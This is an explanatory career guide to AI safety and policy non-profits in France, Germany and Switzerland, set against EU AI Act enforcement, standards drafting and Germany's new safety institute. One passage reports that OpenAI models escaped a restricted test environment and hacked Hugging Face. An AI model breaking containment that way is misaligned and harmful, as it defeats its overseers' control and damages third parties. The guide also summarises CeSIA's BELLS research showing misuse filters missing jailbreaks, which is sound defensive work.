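# Starting a career at AI safety and policy organisations in France, Germany and Switzerland

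## How national organisations influence AI policy

Five non-profit organisations work on AI safety or AI policy from national bases in France, Germany and Switzerland:

- CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, combines research and teaching on AI safety with policy work.
- SaferAI, also French, works on how AI developers should measure and manage the risks of their models.
- The KIRA Center in Berlin is a think tank for advanced AI. A think tank researches policy questions and tries to persuade governments to adopt its proposals.
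- interface, also in Berlin and formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, is a think tank for technology policy in general, from online platforms to computer chips.
- Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank with an AI team in Switzerland and Brussels.

Someone considering a career at a national AI safety or policy organisation usually has alternatives, such as an EU institution or a national ministry. Pay and prospects matter to that decision, but a more basic consideration is whether such an organisation can affect the rules for AI at all, which depends on who makes which rules.

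### Who decides what

The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, then changed the text. Their additions included a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). These models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages.

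The European Commission and the member states share enforcement of the AI Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can comply.

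Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

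A small staff holds these strong powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The law also has a gap in how it covers testing before release. That month, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts such testing, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

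The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement of the Act began (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For most companies, its main effect is delay. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The amendment also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

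The amendment gives the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This part of the amendment matters more to an organisation deciding where to focus its effort, because the AI Office in Brussels now oversees any chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The office's remit also covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

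National governments keep a good deal of power. They vote in the Council on every change to the Act and appoint the authorities that supervise all other AI systems. Many have been slow to appoint them. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Germany's parliament took up its implementing law for debate and a vote on 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark still had no national supervisor that August.

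Governments also pay for computing capacity, host international summits and fund AI safety or security institutes. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. It normally has no power to impose penalties, which is meant to make developers more willing to cooperate. On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set one up, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes a "virtual" institution that begins with existing capacity at two agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency.

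Much about the German institute is still undecided, including its location, legal form and the exact range of risks it will cover. The National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while outside proposals would add chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI. The digital ministry has promised a broader remit in a second phase. This is about as good a chance to influence national policy as a Berlin think tank gets, because the government has committed to the institute but has not settled what it will do.

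### Switzerland makes its own rules

Switzerland is outside the EU and has no vote on the AI Act, but Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must follow it. In early 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and bring it into Swiss law. The government gave an interim account of this work in October 2026. It plans to limit general rules to matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection and non-discrimination, and to make further changes sector by sector, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. Industry standards and voluntary commitments will supplement these rules but won't be legally binding. The public consultation on the binding rules is due in spring 2027.

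None of this is mainly about the dangers of the most capable models. Pressure to address those comes from parliament, ahead of the international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that members of the National Council from every parliamentary group have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. One motion, from Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories, called on the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement. The government shares part of the concern but opposed the motion in November, according to *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (Inside IT, 2026).

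### What a small non-profit can do

A non-profit has no vote in any of these bodies, but it can affect their decisions in four ways:

1. Briefing means meeting officials and members of parliament, or sending them short papers, while they are still forming a position.
2. Answering a consultation means commenting in writing on a draft, such as the Commission's template for fundamental rights assessments, which is open for feedback until 15 January 2027.
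3. Standards work means sitting on the committees that write technical standards, which set out in detail how a company can meet a legal requirement.
4. Contract work means bidding for a tender, a public contract under which a regulator such as the AI Office pays outsiders for research or technical work.

Briefing is the most common of these and the hardest to assess. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* mentions a Pour Demain report on the AI Office's resources, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In a summer 2026 job advertisement, *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, Pour Demain says its advocacy contributed to a statement by the European Parliament and to a hiring round for more than 40 AI Office posts. That may well be true, but it is the organisation's own account, written to attract applicants, and other groups signed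 the same call. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how many of those posts would have existed without the advocacy.

Non-profits also compete with companies for legislators' attention. Just under 30 of the 246 members of the Swiss parliament founded a group on AI in autumn 2026, and it plans to hold two events a year during parliamentary sessions. Its supporting organisations are the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

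A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Following the Code of Practice gives no such presumption. The two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The rest were still in development, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

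The delay has given latecomers more time to join. An anonymous adviser wrote in *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) that standards work was worth considering only for people who could start immediately, because the relevant discussions would last about a year. Nearly three years later, most of the drafting is unfinished. Of the five organisations, only SaferAI specialises in this work.

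### National capital or Brussels?

People who advise on careers in European policy have long disagreed about whether to start in a national capital or at EU level. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the advice slightly favoured national government, though without much confidence. It was aimed mostly at future civil servants, and some of the reasons for it hold up better today than others.

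The main reason to focus on Brussels was that the EU sets commercial rules for one of the world's largest markets, and other countries often copy them, as many did with its data protection law. The market argument has held up well, and American developers now have to answer the AI Office's questions. There is less sign of other countries copying the EU's AI rules. Switzerland, though almost surrounded by EU members, has chosen its own lighter approach, and the Trump administration opposes international regulation. In November 2026 the Commission was still looking for partners for a global agreement.

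The argument against working in Brussels was that the EU had limited powers. It controlled trade and product rules, while national governments controlled defence, foreign policy and their own AI strategies, so the value of a career there depended on commercial regulation turning out to matter for AI. It largely has. A law about products on the internal market now requires developers to guard against loss of control and biological misuse, which few people in 2019 would have considered part of commercial policy. But the division of powers still affects where decisions are made. Germany's National Security Council decided on a safety institute, and the government said in October 2026 that it was expanding its own ability to assess advanced models, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). People interested in security will find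 much of the work in national capitals.

If a small country has little influence in the EU, its citizens do better to work for the EU directly. The Council's voting rules support this argument, since a qualified majority needs governments that represent 65% of the EU's population, which gives large states more influence. An anonymous adviser recalled in 2024 that France and others pushed back against rules for general-purpose models late in the AI Act negotiations, and concluded that staying in one's own capital could make sense. For French and German citizens, the argument therefore favours national work.

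Switzerland has no vote in the EU, but small states have also had room to act outside the EU's procedures. Finland and Norway led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backs, and Switzerland has its summit. It is uncertain whether the proposed body or the summit will produce anything binding.

The remaining reasons concerned careers more than influence. One was that moving from a national government to an EU institution is easier than moving back. Another was that promotion in the Commission is slow, with a real chance of spending years on an unrelated subject such as fisheries. The first is based on routes for civil servants, for example through the Council, and may not apply to think tank staff. The second is weaker now that the AI Office recruits people specifically for AI, but the office is still a small employer, so planning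 on a job there is risky.

The biggest change since 2019 is in the kind of decision at stake. While governments were negotiating the AI Act, a think tank in Paris or Berlin could lobby its own ministry and hope to move a vote in the Council. The Commission decides on enforcement against model developers without such a vote, so the people to talk to are in Brussels. National lobbying becomes more effective again whenever the law is reopened, as it was for the 2026 amendment. National organisations can also appeal to the European Council, the body of national leaders, as CeSIA, Pour Demain and another think tank, The Future Society, did in November 2026 when they wrote to ask for full enforcement of the rules on frontier models. On balance, the AI Act has made Brussels the better place to work on general-purpose models, while capitals remain better for work on safety institutes, national supervisors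 and summits.

Three of the five organisations also work or have recruited in London or Brussels, so describing the group as "outside London and Brussels" is only partly accurate. SaferAI also works from London. Pour Demain's advertisement, which closed on 31 August 2026, was for its European branch and offered a policy track based in Brussels and a research track with frequent trips there. interface advertised for a policy researcher in Brussels, with a deadline of 22 November 2026, though that post concerned online platforms, not AI safety. An applicant who wants to stay in Berlin or Zurich, or who hopes to get to Brussels, should check the location of each post, since it may not be in the organisation's home country.

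## France: CeSIA and SaferAI

CeSIA and SaferAI both have roots in EffiSciences, a French organisation that ran training courses in responsible AI. Siméon Campos co-founded EffiSciences before he started SaferAI, where he is now a board member, according to the OECD profile *Siméon Campos*. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences until 2024. CeSIA now teaches, publishes and campaigns, while SaferAI develops methods for managing AI risk and tries to get them into standards and company policies.

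### CeSIA

CeSIA began in March 2024. In the run-up to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers, according to its introductory post. In a 2026 CV, Segerie puts the team at seven people.

CeSIA's early funding came mainly from philanthropic funders: Effektiv Spenden, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a new Swedish foundation. Some grants covered general costs and others paid for particular projects. CeSIA did not publish the amounts in that post, so applicants may want to ask how long the current funding will last.

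Teaching is the oldest part of CeSIA's work. Since 2022, Segerie has taught the Turing Seminar, a course on the safety of general-purpose AI, at ENS Ulm and in a master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay. He describes it as the first university-accredited course of its kind in the EU. CeSIA's introductory post makes the claim for France and puts a question mark after continental Europe.

The course textbook is the AI Safety Atlas, which CeSIA publishes online. Segerie, the Atlas's scientific director, says more than 1,000 students have used it. Most of its funding came from a single grant-maker, Ryan Kidd, through the platform Manifund.

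CeSIA has also done technical research. Its main early project, BELLS, tests the filters meant to catch misuse of a language model, not the model itself. Every filter did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), with detection rates below 34.2%. At the time, CeSIA presented research as one of its four main activities, but the three tracks now in Segerie's CV (France, Europe and international work) are all about policy. Someone who mainly wants to do experiments may want to ask CeSIA how much technical research it still does.

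#### Policy work and the Red Lines call

CeSIA began its work in France with round tables between AI companies and public bodies such as the data protection authority and the national cybersecurity agency. It advised the government on setting up a national body to evaluate AI. Segerie has spoken twice at the French Senate, including in front of the minister for AI. In May 2026, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation, surveyed public and philanthropic funders for their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*.

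CeSIA commented on all three drafts of the EU's Code of Practice and now works under contract for the AI Office. Its best-known project, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks governments to agree on AI uses and capabilities that nobody should be allowed to develop or deploy. CeSIA initiated and coordinated the call, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented it at the UN General Assembly. Segerie counts more than 200 signatories, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state, though CeSIA put the number of former heads of state at 11 in a May 2026 hiring post.

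The call has given CeSIA access to officials, though it has not led to a treaty. In February 2026, CeSIA held a workshop on red lines at the AI summit in Delhi with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO.

#### The OpinionWay poll

CeSIA also commissions opinion research. In spring 2026 it published a survey of French attitudes to AI by the polling company OpinionWay. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily, according to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights, and 75% feared losing control of some AI systems.

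These results support CeSIA's claim that few French people want to speed AI up. They do not show a majority for slowing it down, since half of the respondents gave neither answer. When asked whether AI should be oriented above all towards "safety, rights and ethics" or towards "performance and innovation", 62% of respondents chose the first and 21% the second, but many people presumably want both. CeSIA did not give the sample size in the newsletter, which makes the figures harder to judge.

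CeSIA published the poll shortly before a meeting of G7 ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026 and argued that the results gave France a democratic mandate to seek an agreement on AI safety. It then used the same results in a hiring post, where it described the gap between public opinion and government policy as large and "underexploited" and invited applicants to help close it. Over the following 18 months, CeSIA aimed to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones, including mandatory disclosure and evaluations that do not depend on a company's goodwill.

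### SaferAI

SaferAI works on risk management, risk modelling, standards and policy. It publishes less about itself than CeSIA does. An early 2026 job advertisement, SaferAI's *Research Scientist*, gave neither a headcount nor the names of donors. Six people signed its main 2025 study as SaferAI researchers, one of whom had since left, which suggests a small organisation. Applicants may want to ask about both staff and funding.

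SaferAI's job advertisements give less space to policy work than to the other three areas. On its careers page in April 2025, SaferAI mentioned a hearing at OPECST, the French parliament's office for science and technology, and membership of an OECD task force for the G7. The task force wrote a framework under which AI developers report on their own risk management.

#### How the company ratings work

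AI companies publish documents that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. SaferAI uses these documents to score each company from 0% to 100%. The December 2025 edition, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), compares 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

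One criterion is that a company should have a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it documents a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The median was 0%. A score of 0% means the document doesn't mention the point, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains, and 100% means exemplary practice.

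The criteria fall into four groups. The table shows the median score for each group, and the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Group | What SaferAI looks for | Median | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and to work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
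| Risk treatment | Safeguards against theft and misuse of models, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decisions and what becomes public | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%). The imaginary company would reach 54%, three times the overall median of 18%. This is the most useful finding for a regulator because it suggests that companies could do much better by copying measures their competitors have already adopted.

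The thresholds in the second row are central to SaferAI's approach. A company decides how much risk it will accept. It then sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills, and pairs it with a level of protection. If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to have that protection in place, and it should stop development or release if it cannot. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

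The ratings measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and they assess whether a commitment exists more than whether it is any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits and accept that scoring involves judgement. Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 edition left out some of its safety work. SaferAI also set the standard it grades companies against, since the criteria follow a framework that Campos and others proposed. It says it helped draft the risk management policy of G42, one of the 12 companies it then graded, which is a possible conflict of interest but does not make the scores wrong.

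The ratings attract attention, and companies' scores have changed. Meta's rose from 14% in the 2024 edition to 22% in the July 2025 edition, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). It is impossible to say whether the ratings contributed to the increase.

#### Risk modelling

A risk model breaks a possible harm into the steps that lead to it, then estimates how much AI makes each step easier or more likely. SaferAI has built nine such models for cyberattacks and says it is helping several AI safety institutes with theirs. It has also begun research on loss of control over AI.

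The difficult part is connecting test results to the real world. A model may do well on an exam-style test without giving an attacker much practical help, so researchers have to consult specialists and estimate how the two relate. Much of this remains unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys the field's unsolved questions, and two SaferAI staff members, Henry Papadatos and James Gealy, are among its 29 authors.

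### How a standard is drafted

James Gealy, who leads SaferAI's standards work, is one of the project leaders for EN 18228, a standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* explains that EN 18228 is meant to help companies comply with Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. The standard therefore deals mainly with products such as hiring software, and only indirectly with the most capable general-purpose models.

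The 2026 draft is 71 pages long. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level itself, according to the text on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. For example, a company that sells hiring software would have to decide how much risk of unfair rejection may remain, and be able to justify its decision.

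A standard like this passes through five steps, and a standards researcher has something to do at each of them:

1. **National committee.** Experts usually join through a national standards body. Luxembourg's AI committee has 28 delegates, who can take part in both European and international work, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The researcher's task here is to win national colleagues over to a position.
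2. **European drafting.** Work on EN 18228 began in April 2024, as the project record in DIN's *AI Risk Management* shows. It takes place in a working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 had declined to write the text together with the international bodies ISO and IEC because of the specific European context, according to ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation. The researcher proposes clauses and argues over wording. Small choices matter, since "shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.
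3. **Public enquiry.** The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment at this stage, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. People in a member country can comment even if they do not belong to its standards body, as ETUC (2025) points out. Finland collected comments from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS (2026). Germany did so from 11 September to 11 November on a German and English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The researcher reads the whole draft, works out what each clause would mean in practice and submits replacement text.
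4. **Comment resolution.** The working group decides which comments to accept. A researcher defends earlier wording here or negotiates a compromise, and project leaders have to keep the text consistent.
5. **Approval and publication.** The forecast publication date for EN 18228 is 30 March 2027. After that the Commission still has to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal before companies get the legal benefit of following it. For EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, this took from 12 July to 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

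The last two steps may be shorter than usual. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed key AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, and to defer comments to the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also asked for a small group, limited to experts who were already active, to finish six delayed drafts. Both decisions favour people who joined early, so someone who starts now will probably have more influence on the next version of EN 18228, or on newer projects, than on the version due in March.

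Some of those newer projects relate more directly to advanced AI. Gealy edits an international document on how to test large language models and leads early work at ISO and IEC on the safety of AI models and systems, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily see who influences this process. The European Ombudsman received a complaint that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish the names and interests of JTC 21's members. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make AI standard-setting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Better disclosure would also help SaferAI's applicants, who now have to rely largely on SaferAI's own account of what its experts changed.

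### Contracts with the AI Office

Both organisations have won work from the AI Office. The Commission is buying specialist analysis for its small evaluation team. The contractors advise the AI Office, which makes all enforcement decisions.

SaferAI's contract covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI supplies risk models, tracks new AI model releases and safeguards, and regularly briefs the AI Office. Other members of its consortium do the rest of the work. In early 2026, SaferAI was looking for a research scientist to lead its part, run workshops with officials and partners to choose the most important scenarios, and estimate real risk from test results.

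CeSIA's contract covers harmful manipulation, where an AI system influences what people believe or do in ways that harm them. CeSIA's partners are Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and its own focus is risk modelling. Segerie says the work runs from 2026 to 2028.

These contracts offer people starting out unusually direct contact with a regulator, but candidates for a post that depends on one may want to ask what happens when it ends. A non-profit that earns money from the AI Office may also find it harder to criticise the office in public, though CeSIA has continued to campaign, for example with its November 2026 letter to national leaders.

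### Checking the claims of influence

Segerie writes in his CV that the final draft of the Code of Practice includes CeSIA's recommendations "verbatim", but he does not identify the passages. SaferAI calls itself a primary contributor to the Code and to EU standards.

One part of the final Code, Commitment 8, closely resembles SaferAI's ideas. It requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires adequate resources and a healthy risk culture, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). SaferAI rates developers on much the same things, including board oversight, clear decision-making, advisers who can challenge decisions, audits and risk culture.

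This similarity is weak evidence of authorship. According to the European Commission's report, these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, and SaferAI took many of its criteria from those industries too. MLex reports that SaferAI's July 2025 ratings also used the Code as a reference, so some of the similarity may come from the Code's influence on SaferAI. The claim about standards is easier to accept, because other organisations list Gealy's role in EN 18228. That role shows that SaferAI contributed to the draft, but not which clauses it wrote.

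### The jobs and the two workplaces

The table lists posts that the two organisations advertised in 2026. Applications to CeSIA closed on 22 May 2026. SaferAI accepted applications for its research scientist post until it found someone, so the listed posts may no longer be open.

| Organisation | Post | Advertised | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | Head of policy analysis | May 2026 | Decide what CeSIA works on, write public analysis and private briefings, manage a few analysts and fellows |
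| CeSIA | Head of communications or communications lead | May 2026 | Run strategy, messaging, press relations and crisis communications |
| CeSIA | Operations and executive associate | May 2026 | Support the leadership team |
| SaferAI | Research scientist, risk modelling | Early 2026 | Lead SaferAI's part of the AI Office contract |
| SaferAI | Standards researcher | May 2026 | Draft standards, take part in committees, analyse the effect of proposed wording |
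| SaferAI | Research scientist or engineer | Summer 2026 | Test AI models, write threat models and risk reports, work with AI developers on safeguards |

The duties for the last two posts come from short AI-written summaries on two pages of a jobs site, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, titled *Standards Researcher* and *Research Scientist / Engineer*. The second page also lists a risk modelling lead at SaferAI. Both research posts there were open to people in Paris, London or San Francisco.

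CeSIA suits people who like to explain and persuade. Its staff write for ministers, journalists and the public, often to meet a deadline such as a summit or a G7 meeting. Its 2026 hiring post opens with a long comparison between AI companies today and banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which is typical of its style. CeSIA has about seven employees, so one person may have to handle a whole function, and priorities can change quickly with the political calendar.

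At SaferAI the audience is smaller and more specialised, and the work is slower. EN 18228 is forecast to take almost three years from the start of the project to publication. The standards researcher could expect two to six trips a year to meetings, and much of the rest of the job is close reading and redrafting. Experience from outside AI can be very useful. Gealy spent 15 years testing and operating spacecraft before moving into AI standards.

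## Germany and Switzerland: KIRA, interface and Pour Demain

KIRA, interface and Pour Demain are think tanks, but they offer very different jobs. KIRA is a handful of people who work only on advanced AI. interface has about ten times KIRA's budget and spreads it across many areas of technology policy. Pour Demain is Swiss, though most of the AI posts it advertised in 2026 required regular time in Brussels.

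### KIRA Center

KIRA, the Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (Centre for AI Risks and Impacts), is a small non-profit company. Daniel Privitera founded it and still runs it, according to a speaker profile, AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*. KIRA joined Germany's public lobby register in January 2024. Organisations that try to influence the German parliament or government use the register to disclose their staff, spending and donors. KIRA's entry of 30 June 2026, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), gives a good picture of its goals and budget.

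Early on, KIRA pushed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models and to make their developers, not just the companies using them, responsible for transparency and testing. When EU negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023, KIRA urged the German government to approve them in the Council.

#### The campaign for a German AI security institute

KIRA's main national campaign has been for a government institute that tests advanced AI models. In October 2024, Privitera and Leicht (2024), in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, complained that other countries were setting up AI security bodies and hiring technical specialists while Germany showed too little determination. A full proposal followed in March 2025. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, gave the institute three tasks:

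1. Spot new developments in AI early and work out what they mean for policy.
2. Advise the federal government on AI and national security.
3. Do technical research on threats to national security that involve AI.

KIRA published the text in a specialist news service and sent it to the Chancellery and three ministries. One of its arguments was that Germany, without its own experts, would depend on Britain or the United States to share their findings in time and would struggle to judge those findings. The EU's AI Office could not fill the gap, because it is a regulator with no mandate for national security.

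The table compares KIRA's proposal with the situation in late 2026. Details of the government's plans come from Pralle and colleagues, Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

| | What KIRA proposed | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advice and research, no regulation | The same |
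| Subject | Risks to national security | Mainly cyber risks at first, increasingly also loss of control, with a broader remit promised |
| Legal form | A limited company owned by the federal government | Undecided |
| Relation to regulators | Clear separation from the Federal Network Agency | The Federal Network Agency is one of the two agencies that run the first phase |
| Budget | About €60 million a year, as in Britain | No concrete long-term plan as of 27 October 2026 |
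| Location | None specified | Berlin for the first phase, undecided after that |

KIRA has got the kind of institute it wanted, but so far without the structure or the money. The Federal Network Agency's role could become a problem. Because the agency helps enforce the AI Act in Germany, developers may worry that it will use confidential information they share with the institute to ask the European Commission to take action. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share only general findings with the two agencies.

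The legal form matters mainly for hiring, because federally funded bodies are normally not allowed to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. KIRA wants an exemption for the institute and points to SPRIND, a government-owned company that funds high-risk inventions, as a model.

KIRA cannot take sole credit for the government's decision. Germany had already endorsed the idea of such institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and German AI researchers called for one in an open letter in early 2025. The digital industry association Bitkom joined the call, and its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), published that June, cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against German banks also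 drew wider attention to the subject. Still, KIRA was early and had a detailed design ready before the government decided, which is a good result for an organisation of its size.

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, employment and healthcare too, while KIRA and Bitkom want it to concentrate on the most capable models. A harder problem, raised by Wählisch, is that an institute without legal powers depends on companies for access and may hesitate to criticise them. It also cannot make a company delay a release, so Wählisch wants the government to decide in advance which authority must act when the institute finds a serious danger. Fox and Leicht's proposal separates the institute from regulators but does not settle who acts on its findings, a question that a think tank in Berlin could usefully work on.

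#### Computing capacity and international work

In September 2025 the digital ministry held a consultation on data centres. KIRA answered with a 31-page study that estimated how much computing capacity Germany would need for AI and suggested how to build it. It recommended bringing political responsibilities together, speeding up planning and permits, and better protecting data centres against hackers. KIRA sent the study to members of parliament, the Chancellery and five ministries.

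This proposal calls for more AI infrastructure. KIRA is concerned about AI's risks but also wants to make Germany stronger in AI. Philip Fox, its European AI Policy Lead, also co-wrote a scenario in which AI leaves Europe economically and politically sidelined (Europe 2031, *Summary*, 2026). Applicants who mainly want to slow AI development may fit in better at CeSIA.

KIRA's staff have also worked on two influential international documents. Privitera is a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Fox co-authored the 2025 and 2026 editions, according to Europe 2031's *About*. Privitera was also a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. An official role like this is better evidence of influence than CeSIA's and SaferAI's general statements about their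 contributions to the Code. But these roles went to individuals rather than to KIRA, so a new employee is unlikely to get one.

#### How many jobs KIRA can pay for

According to the lobby register, which gives amounts as ranges, KIRA received between €170,001 and €180,000 in donations in 2025 and no public grants above €10,000. The GTR Foundation gave €110,001–120,000, Reinhard Wiesemann €30,001–40,000 and Mercator Stiftung €10,001–20,000.

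The GTR Foundation's share was therefore between 61% (€110,001 of €180,000) and 71% (€120,000 of €170,001). If a post costs €55,000 a year, KIRA's total donations pay for three posts and leave at most €15,000 for rent, travel and events. Without the GTR Foundation, between €50,000 and €70,000 would remain, enough for about one post.

The €55,000 figure is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given KIRA's own numbers. KIRA spent €110,001–120,000 on advocacy in 2025 and reported the equivalent of 2.25 full-time employees for this work, which comes to about €49,000–53,000 per full-time employee. As a total cost, including the employer's social contributions, €55,000 would pay for only a modest salary.

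A vacancy at KIRA therefore probably depends on someone leaving or a donor giving more. Anyone who gets an offer should ask how long the GTR Foundation has committed its money and whether KIRA has reserves. KIRA's funding prospects may have improved since 2025, because the government's decision to create an institute is a success it can show donors.

The June 2026 register entry names Privitera, Fox and Anton Leicht as lobbyists for KIRA. If the same three did this work in 2025, at least one of them did it part-time. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*. MINT Research's *Anton Leicht* describes Leicht as a doctoral candidate who had studied philosophy and public policy and worked in German and EU politics. The profile has no date, so applicants may want to check Leicht's current role at KIRA.

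These backgrounds suggest that KIRA values clear argument and political experience at least as much as technical training. Its staff write articles and studies, brief officials, advise European governments and organise workshops. Because the team is so small, a new employee would probably do some of each. Applicants can look for vacancies on KIRA's website.

### interface

interface used to go by the name Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, roughly "New Responsibility Foundation". The old name was a little misleading, since interface is legally an association and gets most of its money from other foundations. Its new subtitle, "Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe", fits an organisation that works on EU as well as German policy.

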